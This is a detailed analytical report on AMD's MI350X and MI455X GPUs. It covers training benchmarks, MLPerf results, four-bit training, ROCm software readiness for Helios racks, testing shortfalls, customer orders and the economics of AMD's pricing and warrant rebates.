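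The checks seem to work. Meta trains dozens of models on both vendors' chips, and the training loss, which measures a model's errors, differs by less than 0.3% between the two vendors, even in runs on several thousand GPUs. This is good evidence that the MI350X computes correctly at this scale, but it reveals little about how often the runs had to restart.

AMD's monitoring data also lagged behind Nvidia's at first. Meta added a tool that compares traces from both vendors' chips, along with the measurements its engineers were used to, such as how busy each chip's compute units and memory are. A cloud company that rents out MI350X machines would have to provide something similar, or its customers would find slow jobs much harder to diagnose.

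### Language models at Meta, Zyphra and a university

Meta has also trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs. Zhang and colleagues say they optimized this training successfully but leave analysis of its performance to future work, so it is unclear how large the models were, how long the runs lasted or how the MI350X's training speed compared with the B200's.

Zyphra, a small AI company, pretrained a mixture-of-experts model named ZAYA1 on MI300X GPUs in 2025. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Zyphra's work shows that a company without Meta's resources can complete this stage on AMD's chips. But ZAYA1 has 8.3 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as DeepSeek-V3, so training it puts much less strain on the network and on the software that divides a model among GPUs.

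A test at a German university supercomputing centre in Erlangen is less encouraging. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured training and inference with popular open-source tools on four GPUs in one machine. These are the MI300X's results at its highest power setting, compared with Nvidia's H200 at its own:

| Task | MI300X speed relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Generating images with Stable Diffusion, training | 85% |
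| Llama 3 8B, inference | 77% |
| Classifying images with ResNet-50, training | 71% |
| Classifying images with a transformer, training | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B, pretraining | 49% |

The MI300X has more memory than the H200 and slightly more bandwidth, so the Erlangen researchers blame the software for much of the gap. They found that AMD's tools sometimes took 15 minutes to start training. The MI300X also did much worse at training Llama than at running it, which fits the argument that training is harder to support.

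The researchers say that common tools often default to slower, more precise arithmetic on AMD's chips, but they didn't test how much this affected the results. Their absolute speeds for Llama training look wrong. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the H200's published rate would require about 1,640 trillion operations a second, well above the 989 trillion they list as its peak. The ratio between the two chips' speeds is reliable only if the same error affects both.

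Even so, the test probably reflects what a small team would have experienced on the MI300X with standard tools and no special tuning. The chip dates from 2023, and the language-model tests allowed ROCm versions as old as 6.3. Newer hardware and software should do better, but Meta's 1.5-fold gains from tuning the MI350X suggest that standard settings are still much slower than tuned ones.

### AMD's results in MLPerf Training

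MLPerf Training measures how many minutes a system needs to train a model to a fixed level of quality. AMD entered its largest set of results so far in version 6.0, published in June 2026. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, describe AMD's entries, and MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects statements from all the participants. The table sets AMD's results beside the largest DeepSeek-V3 run that the cloud company CoreWeave reported on Nvidia's chips:

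| Model and task | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining | 8 MI355X | Within about 5% of 8 B200s |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 8 MI355X | Within about 5% of 8 B200s |
| FLUX.1, an image generator | 64 MI325X | AMD's first entry on several machines |
| FLUX.1 | 512 MI300X, run by Oracle with AMD | As many GPUs as the largest Nvidia entry for this model |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 8,192 GB300, run by CoreWeave | 2.02 minutes |

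AMD is competitive on a single server. Its time for Llama 2 70B on the MI355X improved by 19% in seven months. Ten other companies entered results on AMD's hardware, and their results for the two Llama models were within 6% of AMD's own. Customers can therefore expect to reproduce these speeds on the same models.

Neither Llama test closely resembles training a frontier model. The Llama 3.1 8B test starts from random weights, according to *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026), but the model is small enough to train on one server. The Llama 2 test trains only a set of small matrices added to the model and leaves the original 70 billion weights unchanged, so it needs far less memory and communication than full training.

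The FLUX.1 result shows that ROCm can keep 512 GPUs working together. In AMD's 64-GPU run, each GPU held a copy of the model and trained on different images, so the GPUs mainly had to combine their weight changes. Training a large mixture-of-experts model also requires GPUs to exchange tokens in both directions in every expert layer.

Other companies may have trained language models on several AMD machines for this round. Cisco describes a cluster of MI350X GPUs and says that doubling the number of GPUs gave 76–80% of the ideal gain in language-model pretraining. But Cisco also describes Nvidia clusters, and doesn't say which vendor's chips the figure applies to.

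### Training with four-bit numbers

AMD's Llama results relied on MXFP4, a four-bit format that many companies already use for inference. The MI355X can do arithmetic roughly twice as fast in MXFP4 as with eight-bit numbers, but training in it is difficult because each number can take only a few values and groups of 32 share a scaling factor. If one number in a group is much larger than the rest, the factor has to be large enough to fit it, and the small ones may all be rounded to zero.

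AMD reduces this problem by mixing the numbers with a fixed operation called a Hadamard transform before rounding them. If a block of sixteen numbers contains one 16 and fifteen zeros, the transform turns it into sixteen numbers that are each either 4 or -4. These are much easier to store accurately, and because the software transforms both matrices in the same way, the transforms cancel out when it multiplies them. A random version of the transform failed to keep training stable. Most of the instability came from rounding in the calculation of weight changes, a step that doesn't exist in inference.

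The method was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 2 70B didn't reach the required quality with four-bit numbers alone. AMD's software therefore trained it in MXFP4 for most of the run, then switched to eight-bit numbers to recover the lost accuracy. A team training a new model wouldn't know in advance whether or when to switch. It might use eight-bit numbers throughout and accept a slower run, because an error that appears after several weeks could waste more time than MXFP4 saves.

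### What frontier-scale runs would still have to show

Nvidia widened its lead in public evidence about training in November. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that only Nvidia's platform had results on every test in MLPerf Training 6.1. The tests included reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to improve a model after pretraining. Koparkar, who works for Nvidia, doesn't mention AMD, and it is unclear whether AMD took part.

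The largest runs in that round used 10,240 Nvidia GPUs, 20 times as many as the biggest AMD run in June. On DeepSeek-V3, going from 256 Rubin GPUs to 1,024 cut the training time from 16 minutes to about four, which is 97% of the ideal speedup. Nvidia's customers also lose efficiency in very large systems. In June, going from 2,048 GPUs to 8,192 made CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 training only 2.7 times as fast, or 69% of the ideal, though CoreWeave called the scaling near-linear. AMD has no public figures at either scale.

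Most of MLPerf's large runs last only minutes, which is too short to establish how reliable either company's systems are. At the failure rate in the example above, a four-minute run on 10,000 GPUs would almost always finish without a fault, while a two-month run would have nearly 300 faults. AMD (2026) accepts that deployment after a benchmark is a separate test. It offers Primus-SaFE, a program that monitors a cluster and helps training recover from faults, but there are no public measurements of how well it works in a long run.

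A lab considering AMD for a frontier model would want to know how fast a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters trains on several thousand AMD GPUs, averaged over weeks and including the time lost to every restart. It would also want to know how often the run stopped and whether the finished model was as good as one trained on Nvidia's chips. Meta's language-model clusters are large enough to provide much of this data, so the analysis Meta has promised could be more informative than another round of MLPerf.

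## How ready the software is for the MI455X

Nearly all the results so far come from the MI355X and older chips, and Helios buyers can't assume the MI455X will match them. AMD gave the new chip a different instruction set, so its engineers have to rewrite the kernels they tuned for the old one. In July 2026, the public software could run a few models on a single machine. By October, AMD had filled many of the gaps in its libraries, but it still didn't list the MI455X as supported for vLLM and SGLang.

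### Why MI355X kernels need rewriting

Customers can recompile ordinary HIP code for the new chip, usually with few changes. Tuned kernels are harder to move, because programmers have picked their instructions, and decided which thread holds which number, to suit one design. Shan and colleagues and Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026), in *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*, describe the main changes:

| | MI355X | MI455X |
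|---|---|---|
| Threads in a wavefront | 64 | 32 |
| Matrix instructions | MFMA | WMMA |
| Registers each thread can use | Up to 256 | Up to 1,024 |
| Circuit for copying blocks of data into a compute unit | None | Tensor Data Mover |
| Main caches | A small L2 cache on each of eight dies, plus a shared Infinity Cache | Two L2 caches of 96 megabytes each |
| Four-bit formats | MXFP4 | MXFP4 and NVFP4 |

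The smaller wavefront affects almost every matrix kernel. AMD's matrix instructions mostly produce a 16 × 16 block of results, or 256 numbers. Each thread holds four of them in a wavefront of 64 threads and eight in a wavefront of 32. A kernel written for four numbers per thread will therefore read from the wrong places. AMD fixed a fault of this kind in ROCm 10.1. Some eight-bit matrix multiplications and expert kernels had returned wrong results on the MI455X, partly because they were written for a fixed wavefront size.

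Registers are the fastest storage on the chip, and having four times as many lets each thread keep more of its data in them. But a wavefront whose 32 threads each use 1,024 four-byte registers takes up 128 kilobytes, which is all the register space in one of a compute unit's four sections. GPUs normally hide memory delays by switching to another wavefront while the first waits for data. If one wavefront fills the section, there is no other to switch to, so the kernel has to request data well before using it.

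The Tensor Data Mover makes this easier. The kernel specifies a block of data, and the circuit copies it from the GPU's main memory into the compute unit's local memory while the threads keep calculating. It can also deliver one block to several compute units. In a matrix multiplication, neighbouring units often need the same part of the first matrix and different parts of the second. The MI455X can read the shared part from its L2 cache once and copy it to all of them. AMD says this delivers up to four times as much data per read, though Cozma and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the cache or main memory any faster.

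A kernel copied from an older chip won't use the new circuit, and it may also load its data at the wrong time. Meta's best setting for the MI350X, which loads data about two steps ahead, probably won't be the best for the MI455X.

Some of Meta's other lessons may also need revising. Atomic additions were slow on the MI350X because they involved eight separate caches. The MI455X has only two L2 caches, so atomic additions may be faster on it. If so, Meta could simplify some of the kernels it rewrote to avoid them, but its engineers would have to measure that.

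### Whether the new design makes CUDA easier to port

AMD's chip design has moved away from its own older chips and closer to Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues even call the MI455X's instruction set a clone of that of Nvidia's Hopper.

The MI455X has 32 threads in a warp, as CUDA programmers have always been able to assume, so 32-bit records of active threads no longer cause a fault when code is ported. AMD's and Nvidia's chips now also have similar memory hierarchies. Shan and colleagues expect this to help AMD's own kernel writers, who have long struggled with the delays between memory levels in the older design.

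Many of the best Hopper kernels rely on Nvidia's Tensor Memory Accelerator, which does almost exactly what AMD's Tensor Data Mover does. A programmer porting one of these kernels can probably keep its overall plan for loading data and computing.

The matrix calculation will still need rewriting. On Hopper, groups of warps work together on large matrix instructions, and on Blackwell two of the GPU's processors can share one such instruction. The MI455X mostly keeps its predecessor's 16 × 16 blocks, with each wavefront working alone, so "clone" is too strong a word. Nvidia's customers are now tuning kernels for Blackwell, and these will be harder to move to the MI455X than Hopper kernels.

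The MI455X can also run models compressed to NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, without converting them first. In MXFP4, each group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor that has to be a power of two. The largest four-bit value in both formats is 6, so if the largest number in a group is 6.6, MXFP4 has to double its scale, which makes every number in the group half as precise. NVFP4 can use a factor of 1.125 instead, and its groups have only 16 numbers, so one large value reduces the precision of fewer others.

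This should save work for customers who download models in NVFP4. But the MI355X has no circuits for the format, so AMD's engineers have no NVFP4 kernels of their own to adapt and must write new ones.

No one has yet published an account of moving a large CUDA program to the MI455X. Meta's port was to the MI350X, so it can't show how much the similarities help.

### The software in July 2026

In late July, Shan and colleagues examined the public code for the MI455X layer by layer. They found that AMD had most of what it needed to run a model on one machine, but that no layer yet supported wide expert parallelism.

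| Layer | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Code for building it for the MI455X | Active support in the packages users could download |
| AITER and FlyDSL kernels | Well over a hundred proposed changes since spring | A finished kernel for wide expert parallelism |
| MoRI | KV cache transfers | Exchange of tokens among experts, in the version SGLang used |
| SGLang | A nightly software image, dated 22 July | Any test of the image |
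| vLLM | Four models, on a simulator and early chips | Steady results, and any use of MoRI |
| ATOM | KV cache transfers over Helios's internal links | Exchange of tokens among experts, and a full test on the MI455X |

PyTorch's developers had accepted the basic change, withdrawn it a day later and accepted it again after a week. AMD then copied it into its own version of PyTorch. The code takes effect only in PyTorch builds that use ROCm 7.14 or later, so it did nothing in the packages then available. Even in a new enough build, PyTorch left out or rejected several of the fastest routines, including Composable Kernel's matrix multiplication and attention.

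The kernel libraries were progressing fastest, although developers closed about a quarter of the proposed changes without merging them. The most important unfinished piece was MegaMoE, which combines sending tokens to experts with the experts' calculations. AMD was tuning its main kernel for the 384 experts in DeepSeek V4 and had validated it only for eight-bit inputs with four-bit weights.

Part of the problem in SGLang was that its image contained a June version of MoRI without the support for 32-thread wavefronts that AMD had already added. The new support was also in a part of MoRI that SGLang didn't call. Shan and colleagues expected wide expert parallelism to work once AMD connected that part to SGLang. MoRI's other half, which moves KV caches, didn't need the new support because it runs on the host computer and the network card and doesn't depend on the GPU's instruction set.

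vLLM's developers had tuned only one model for speed, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and then withdrew that work until AITER was ready for it. AMD's own engine was no further ahead with experts. AMD had tested ATOM's new cache transfers on eight MI355X machines and on a test system for the new links.

Anyone who received a Helios rack in July and relied on this software would have had no publicly available way to spread a model's experts across the rack's 72 linked GPUs. The rack's fast links should help most with that job.

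### What ROCm 10.1 added

AMD released ROCm 10.1 on 5 October, but its main features have little to do with the MI455X. The release moves customers to PyTorch 2.14, vLLM 0.29 and SGLang 0.5.18. AMD's profiler can now replay a single kernel several times to collect more measurements than the chip can record in one run. Previously, engineers had to restart the whole program. A new library, hipThreads, helps developers move ordinary multi-threaded C++ programs to Radeon and Ryzen chips without a full rewrite.

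The MI455X appears mostly in the detailed changelogs, which have more than 20 entries for it under the name gfx1250. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, can now choose Composable Kernel's matrix multiplications on the chip, which closes part of the gap that Shan and colleagues found in July. AMD also sped up some 16-bit attention kernels by rearranging their data in local memory.

Five of the entries concern Composable Kernel routines that had returned wrong or inaccurate results on the MI455X. One of these errors was intermittent, because the kernel loads one block of data while it computes with another and did not enforce the right order for its reads. AMD also disabled a group of convolution routines, used in training, that could cause random memory faults.

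Early software for a new chip usually has such faults, and it is good that AMD is finding them. But an intermittent wrong answer doesn't stop a program or show up in a speed test, so a developer who used an untested image, such as SGLang's in July, could easily have blamed the model for the error.

The changes to RCCL are the clearest sign that AMD is preparing its software for whole racks. AMD added faster versions of all-reduce and all-gather for the links inside a Helios rack and turned them on by default. It also raised the maximum number of participants these versions can handle from 72 to 144. That matches a full rack with each GPU divided in two, an option AMD offers for running smaller jobs.

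RCCL had serious faults on the new chip too. On GPUs divided in this way, exchanges could hang from the ninth one onwards. AMD fixed this, along with timing errors that sometimes corrupted data. It also wrote an experimental method that uses the Tensor Data Mover to send data between GPUs, but leaves it out of the standard build. So far the method can only copy numbers, so it can't perform an all-reduce, which also has to add them. AMD's profiling plug-ins can't trace the new fast methods. Engineers investigating a slow exchange have to switch those methods off to get a trace, so the trace doesn't show how the fast methods perform.

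### Whether AMD officially supports the chip

In the ROCm 10.1 release notes, AMD limits vLLM and SGLang support to a list of chip families that leaves out the MI455X. The only data-center chips on the list are from the MI300 and MI350 generations. AMD's lists for JAX, TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime also omit the MI455X, as does the table of firmware and drivers for each Instinct GPU, which an operator would normally check before installation. PyTorch has no such list, but AMD warns that support can vary by GPU.

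AMD didn't mention the MI455X when it announced ROCm 10.0 in August. The AMD Skills package, which teaches coding agents to serve models on Instinct GPUs, only covers GPUs up to the MI355X.

These omissions fit badly with AMD's product page for the MI400 series, which says Helios runs on software with "Day-0 support" for PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX, ONNX Runtime, vLLM and Triton. AMD says it was shipping MI455X chips in volume before October, so the public releases for several of these programs came after the hardware and still didn't cover it.

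AMD says a GPU missing from its lists may work with the nightly builds from TheRock. The first Helios customers presumably use these builds, private versions from AMD, or engines they have written themselves. Companies with their own kernel engineers can manage this way, but it probably won't work for those that expect to install a standard release and get help when it breaks.

It is unclear whether AMD has added the MI455X to its lists since October. On its six-week cycle, another release would have been due in mid-November. It is also unclear whether public nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang now run on the chip. AMD first planned to have the tests ready for its July event, then moved the date to October, although its engineers hoped to finish by August or September.

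### The first MI455X results

On 12 November, AMD announced a measured result for the MI455X. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reports that AMD ran DeepSeek-R1 in October at 21,333 tokens per second per GPU, using the set-up of MLPerf's offline test. AMD claims this is up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for a Vera Rubin rack, which would put Nvidia's figure at about 16,400.

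This is good evidence that AMD's kernels have improved a lot since July, when PyTorch's support was still inactive, because untuned code wouldn't run that fast. But AMD ran the test in its own laboratory and didn't submit it to MLPerf, so other companies haven't reviewed it. Peddie advises buyers to compare the number formats, system configurations and software versions before relying on the comparison.

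The test may also not have exercised the hardest part of the software, which is exchanging tokens between GPUs. At four bits per weight, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 gigabytes, which fits in the 432 gigabytes of a single MI455X. AMD could therefore have run a separate copy on each GPU, with no such exchange. It is unclear how many GPUs were used. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes, so at that precision the model has to be split across GPUs. AMD's larger memory is an advantage here, but the result doesn't establish that wide expert parallelism works on Helios. Newer models such as Kimi K3, which needs 1.4 terabytes, will have to be split across several GPUs on either company's chips.

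In July, AMD advertised 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X. According to xpu.pub, the gain on DeepSeek V4 Flash ranges from 4 to 34 times and is largest at the highest speeds per user. The MI355X probably produces very few tokens at those speeds, which would make the ratio large. An operator who sells tokens in bulk will probably see a gain closer to 4 times.

### Why testing holds the software back

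With help from coding agents, AMD's engineers can write kernels for the MI455X faster than they can test them, because they lack stable GPU clusters.

Shan and colleagues complain that AMD's managers quote pass rates for tests that can't block a change. Those rates can look good even where gating tests are missing.

AMD has made some progress on gating, which means blocking code changes that fail tests. In June, vLLM's developers added AMD versions of eight major groups of tests, including tests of attention, the core of the engine, the accuracy of small models and three kinds of speculative decoding. Some of them were evidently unreliable, because a patch in July cleaned up tests that failed at random and prepared others to block changes again.

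AMD missed its July target of 90% parity with CUDA in vLLM's gating tests after the vLLM team lost machines. The SGLang team has had a steadier supply of machines and has moved faster, which suggests that the shortage is the real obstacle.

Gating tests, which run on every change, need far more machines than nightly ones. Suppose a project receives 50 changes a day, and one test takes half an hour on four GPUs. A nightly run occupies those GPUs for 30 minutes, but testing every change takes 25 hours, so one set of four GPUs can't keep up. A project has dozens of such tests, and developers often have to run them again after fixing a mistake.

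The MI455X adds to this burden because its kernels are separate from the MI355X's. A change to a shared engine can work on one chip and fail on the other, so AMD has to test both. AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity, and the 8,000 or so GPUs it planned to add in the second half of 2026 are all MI325X or MI355X chips. They will help AMD's current customers and spare some engineers from waiting, but they can't run kernels written for the MI455X.

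A simulator can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and vLLM's developers used one before they had enough. It can show whether a kernel gives the right answer, but it predicts speed poorly and won't reveal faults that appear only when dozens of real GPUs exchange data.

AMD's tests have missed slowdowns even on its established chips. In ROCm 10.0, several well-known models trained 9–25% slower on the MI350X because one component had started choosing a slower attention kernel. ROCm 10.1 restored the speed for some models, but training BERT and a few others still takes 6–22% longer than it should. A gate that rejected changes when speed fell would probably have caught the problem. In July, AMD had planned such gates for vLLM but did not yet have them in place.

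A more serious fault in the same release can make an all-reduce return wrong numbers on MI350-series GPUs when RCCL uses its low-latency protocol. AMD advises customers to turn that protocol off. Thousands of engineers already use the MI350 series. The MI455X has had far fewer users, so it is likely to have more undiscovered faults.

Network cards are another gap. Even if AMD supplies the Pollara tests that llm-d lacked in July, it will also need to test Vulcano, the newer card that connects Helios GPUs to other racks, usually with two cards per GPU.

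In November AMD also introduced the MI450X, which has the same processors and memory bandwidth as the MI455X but only 288 gigabytes of memory, and gave details of the MI430X, a version for scientific computing due in 2027. Peddie writes that customers can move models among these chips without rewriting code because they share an architecture. The best batch size and the best way to divide a model will still depend on memory, so somebody has to tune and test for each chip.

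Meta's version differs more. Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's order is for a custom chip, chosen for recommendation models, with half the MI455X's compute dies and half its memory stacks. Meta did some of the most thorough public work on the MI350X, but its improvements for the new generation will be tuned for a chip other customers can't buy, and for different models from the ones most of them want to run.

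### How the production schedule affects the software

Outside developers can't test on Helios until someone gives or rents them a system. On 4 August, less than two weeks after AMD announced full production, Lisa Su was still saying in the company's second-quarter results that Helios "begins to ramp" (AMD, 2026).

The first racks were in use by November. *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026) reports that Su told investors AMD had begun volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter. She said the first Helios racks at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running those companies' models. On the same day, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems. Both can be true, because a rack on trial also runs real models, so Su's statement may not mean that the racks were serving the public.

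Lenovo, HPE, Dell and Supermicro were due to start delivering Helios systems as production grew. Peddie dates Supermicro's first shipments to early November. These deliveries matter for software because such manufacturers sell to smaller cloud companies, where a developer can rent a few GPUs for a day.

AMD's sales figures don't show how many racks it has shipped. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports record data-center revenue of $8.5 billion for the third quarter, but this includes server processors, whose sales also more than doubled. AMD doesn't publish unit numbers for its GPUs. For the fourth quarter, it forecasts that total revenue will rise by about 27%, to $17 billion, and expects many more Helios deployments. Some analysts predicted in July that large volumes would come only in 2027, and they could still be right.

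The order in which customers get their racks also affects the public software. The first five customers are among the companies best able to fix it themselves, and they don't have to share their fixes. Anthropic has agreed to help develop ROCm, so some of its improvements should reach other users. But the vLLM and SGLang projects need their own MI455X machines to test changes and reject those that stop the software from working on the chip.

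AMD could make a difference by lending developers just a few racks. One rack could supply 18 four-GPU test machines for public projects, but a test of wide expert parallelism across all 72 GPUs would take up the whole rack each time it ran.

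## What different buyers of Helios need from the software

Gaps in AMD's standard software matter much less to buyers who write much of their own. If vLLM doesn't officially support the MI455X, a lab with its own serving engine may hardly notice, while a company that installs standard releases may be unable to use its racks. Buyers who write much of their own software account for most of the capacity that customers have publicly committed to.

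### Orders and deliveries up to December 2026

These are the main commitments, with delivery news mostly from AMD's results call on 3 November:

| Buyer | Planned use of Helios | Size | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Claude models | Up to 2 gigawatts | First racks running |
| OpenAI | Its GPT models | About 12 gigawatts together with Meta | First racks running, many more due in 2027 |
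| Meta | Mostly recommendation models, on a custom chip | About 12 gigawatts together with OpenAI | First racks running, tests continuing |
| Microsoft | Inference for frontier models, AI customers and Azure's AI services | Not announced | First racks running |
| Oracle | Rental through its cloud | 50,000 GPUs | First racks running |
| TensorWave | Rental to model developers and large inference services | Not announced | Unclear |
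| Vultr | Rental alongside other vendors' chips | Not announced | Pre-orders due to open in the fourth quarter |
| Crusoe | Rental for AI agents | Not announced | Unclear |
| Other companies | Their own models and applications | Not announced | Server makers due to start shipping in the fourth quarter |

The 12 gigawatts is ABI Research's total of 14 minus Anthropic's two. Gergs and Belkhit also describe a data-center design by AMD and Schneider Electric that allows up to 246 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, two gigawatts would power about 8,100 racks, or 585,000 GPUs, though cooling will probably use some of the power. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts the price of a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, so Anthropic's full order could cost more than $40 billion. Oracle's 50,000 GPUs would fill about 700 racks and cost about $3.5 billion to $3.8 billion.

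Kovar reports that an analyst on the November call asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. If that figure is right, most of the 14 gigawatts will arrive in 2028 or later. Some of it will probably use the MI500 and MI600 chips, which AMD plans to release in 2027 and 2028. These customers are therefore relying on AMD's future software as well as its current software.

### Frontier labs

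Anthropic and OpenAI need a good compiler, reliable drivers and firmware, and early access to chips, because they can't easily replace these themselves. They need little from AMD's containers or from public serving engines.

Tom Brown's weekend port of Anthropic's inference software is the best-known evidence that a lab can move to AMD quickly. Shan and colleagues report that Brown used Claude's "/goal" command, which gives the agent a result to work towards. Lisa Su describes what is probably the same event in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the November call. She said the engineer had got Anthropic's latest model running on MI355X racks, with strong performance.

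The port is weak evidence about Helios, because the MI355X has a different instruction set and MI355X systems link only eight GPUs directly to one another. Neither account gives the model's speed or accuracy, or the number of GPUs. A weekend is also too short to find the rare faults that appear over months of use.

OpenAI and AMD are using OpenAI's Triton to optimize GPT models for the MI455X. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how well Triton's compiler uses the new chip's features, such as its circuit for copying blocks of data. A single weakness or improvement in the compiler could change the speed of hundreds of kernels. In July, OpenAI expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter, and its first racks were running by 3 November.

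Both labs can repair most of ROCm themselves, so they most need quick help from AMD with the parts they can't. They should ask for the source code of every important kernel, including those AMD has shipped only in compiled form, and for a deadline for firmware fixes.

### Meta, Microsoft and Oracle

Meta can also do most of its own software work, as its training results on the MI350X show. Microsoft and Oracle need more from AMD because they will rent some of their GPUs to customers who bring their own programs.

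Singal reports that Microsoft will use Helios to run frontier-model inference, serve its AI customers and support Azure's own AI services. If OpenAI is the main user of these racks, as SemiAnalysis believes, its engineers can tune much of the software. Microsoft's other customers will expect popular models to work when they start them. Oracle's needs are probably closer to those of a smaller cloud than to Meta's, despite the size of its order.

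### Meta's half-size MI455X

Meta's custom MI455X has four compute dies and six stacks of memory, half as many as the standard chip. Shan and colleagues add that each stack has eight layers instead of the usual twelve. If each layer holds as much data as in the standard chip, Meta's version has 144 gigabytes of memory, a third of the standard MI455X's and half of the MI350X's.

Meta's recommendation teams chose this design because it gives them more CPU power relative to GPU power. They probably want this because CPUs have to prepare a constant stream of training examples. Nvidia made Meta a similar version of its GB200 rack, called Ariel.

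A large language model needs much more memory. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fit on four standard MI455X GPUs but would need ten of Meta's, and the KV cache would take additional memory. Meta's racks also have only a quarter of the standard rack's capacity for switching data between GPUs, because they have six switches instead of twelve, each with half the bandwidth.

Shan and colleagues call the custom chip "terrible for LLM training & inferencing". They report that Meta settled on it before TBD Lab, its group for frontier language models, could have a say, and that the lab doesn't want it. They expect the lab to choose Nvidia's Rubin instead, which would greatly reduce AMD's sales to Meta. They want AMD to persuade the lab to take the standard MI455X, which they think can compete with Rubin. Mark Zuckerberg has since begun to reconsider how Meta plans its infrastructure, so the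 order may change.

The custom chip's smaller memory could cause trouble even for recommendation models. The large batches that helped Meta's engineers on the MI350X may not fit, and the engineers may have to spread each model over more GPUs.

It is unclear which version of the chip is in Meta's first racks. If the custom chips do well, that will be good news for AMD, but it will be little evidence of how well ROCm serves a language model on a standard Helios rack.

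### Clouds that rent out AMD's chips

A cloud company can't choose the programs its customers run, so it needs much more of AMD's software to work without special treatment. It also needs monitoring that distinguishes a slow program from a faulty GPU, and tests to run on each machine between customers. Meta had to build some of these tools itself.

Gergs and Belkhit describe three clouds that have taken different approaches to Helios:

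- TensorWave rents out only AMD's GPUs. If an important new model runs badly on the MI455X for a month, TensorWave has no Nvidia chips to offer instead. It needs fast support for new models more than the others do.
- Vultr offers several makes of chip. It can put a customer on another vendor's GPUs while AMD fixes a problem, and can therefore afford to offer Helios before all the software is ready.
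- Crusoe is reserving Helios for AI agents. Its customers will need software that handles very long conversations, which was a weakness of AMD's on several models in August.

All three also need room for Helios racks, which are twice the usual width. Visitors to AMD's July event told Gergs and Belkhit that most clouds and data-center landlords have standardized on a different width. If a cloud rebuilds part of a data center for Helios and the software disappoints, switching that space to another vendor's racks may be expensive.

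### Companies that install standard releases

In its July announcement, AMD named AI labs and cloud companies as Helios customers, but no ordinary businesses. AT&T uses Instinct GPUs and ROCm to power OTel 2.0, an open model for telecoms, though AMD doesn't connect this work with Helios.

A bank or manufacturer with few GPU programmers needs a ROCm release that officially supports its chip, serving engine and operating system. It also needs upgrades that don't break its applications, and a supplier who will fix faults the buyer can't diagnose. ROCm 10.1 didn't meet these needs for the MI455X, because AMD left the chip off its support lists for vLLM and SGLang. Such a buyer should probably wait until a standard release includes the MI455X, or rent Helios from a cloud provider that takes responsibility for the software.

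It could also buy a smaller machine. AMD's MI350P card fits in ordinary servers and uses the same instruction set as the MI355X, so it can benefit from kernels AMD has already tuned. AMD estimates that a server with eight of these cards costs about $327,000, roughly a sixteenth of the reported price of a Helios rack.

AMD says the MI350P delivers up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as the competition. It compared one MI350P with one Nvidia H200 NVL, both running Llama 3.3 70B with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. It tested nine levels of simultaneous requests and advertises the best result. AMD doesn't publish a price for the H200 system, so buyers can't check the ratio and should repeat the test with their own models and real price quotes.

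### How a low price can make up for slow software

The hardware cost of a token is the hourly cost of the system divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If one rack costs 20% less per hour than another, it can produce 20% fewer tokens at the same cost per token. A large enough discount can therefore make slow software acceptable.

AMD's claim of up to 30% more tokens per dollar rests on estimates of both speed and price. According to the claim's footnote, AMD estimated in July how fast Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 would run the model Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. It combined the estimates for low, medium and high speeds per user, then divided the result by its own projection of hourly GPU prices.

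A 30% lead would disappear if Helios produced 23% fewer tokens than AMD estimated, or if its hourly price turned out 30% higher, with everything else the same. Software can easily make a 23% difference, as AMD's results on the MI355X have shown. The workload behind AMD's estimate may also not match every buyer's, since coding agents typically send much longer prompts and get much shorter answers.

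OpenAI and Meta could pay far less than other customers because their rebates are warrants, or rights to buy AMD shares at a price set in advance. They can use more of the warrants as they buy more computing capacity and as AMD's share price rises. SemiAnalysis's figure for the rebates, about 105% of the purchase price, assumes that they meet every condition, including the final share-price target of $600.

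A rough calculation shows how the rebate could get so large:

1. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, reports that OpenAI and Meta could together own about a sixth of AMD.
2. AMD recorded a cost of $1,097 million for the warrants in the third quarter. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) puts this at 66 cents per diluted share, which implies about 1.66 billion shares.
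3. For the two customers to own a sixth of the company, AMD would have to issue about 330 million new shares. At $600 each, these would be worth about $200 billion.
4. If the customers used all 12 gigawatts for standard Helios racks at the reported price, they would pay roughly $245 billion to $270 billion.

The shares would then cover about 75–80% of the cost, assuming the customers pay almost nothing for them. The true percentage is probably higher, because some of the power will go to cooling and Meta's smaller chips should cost less. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 105% is therefore plausible, although its calculation is behind a paywall.

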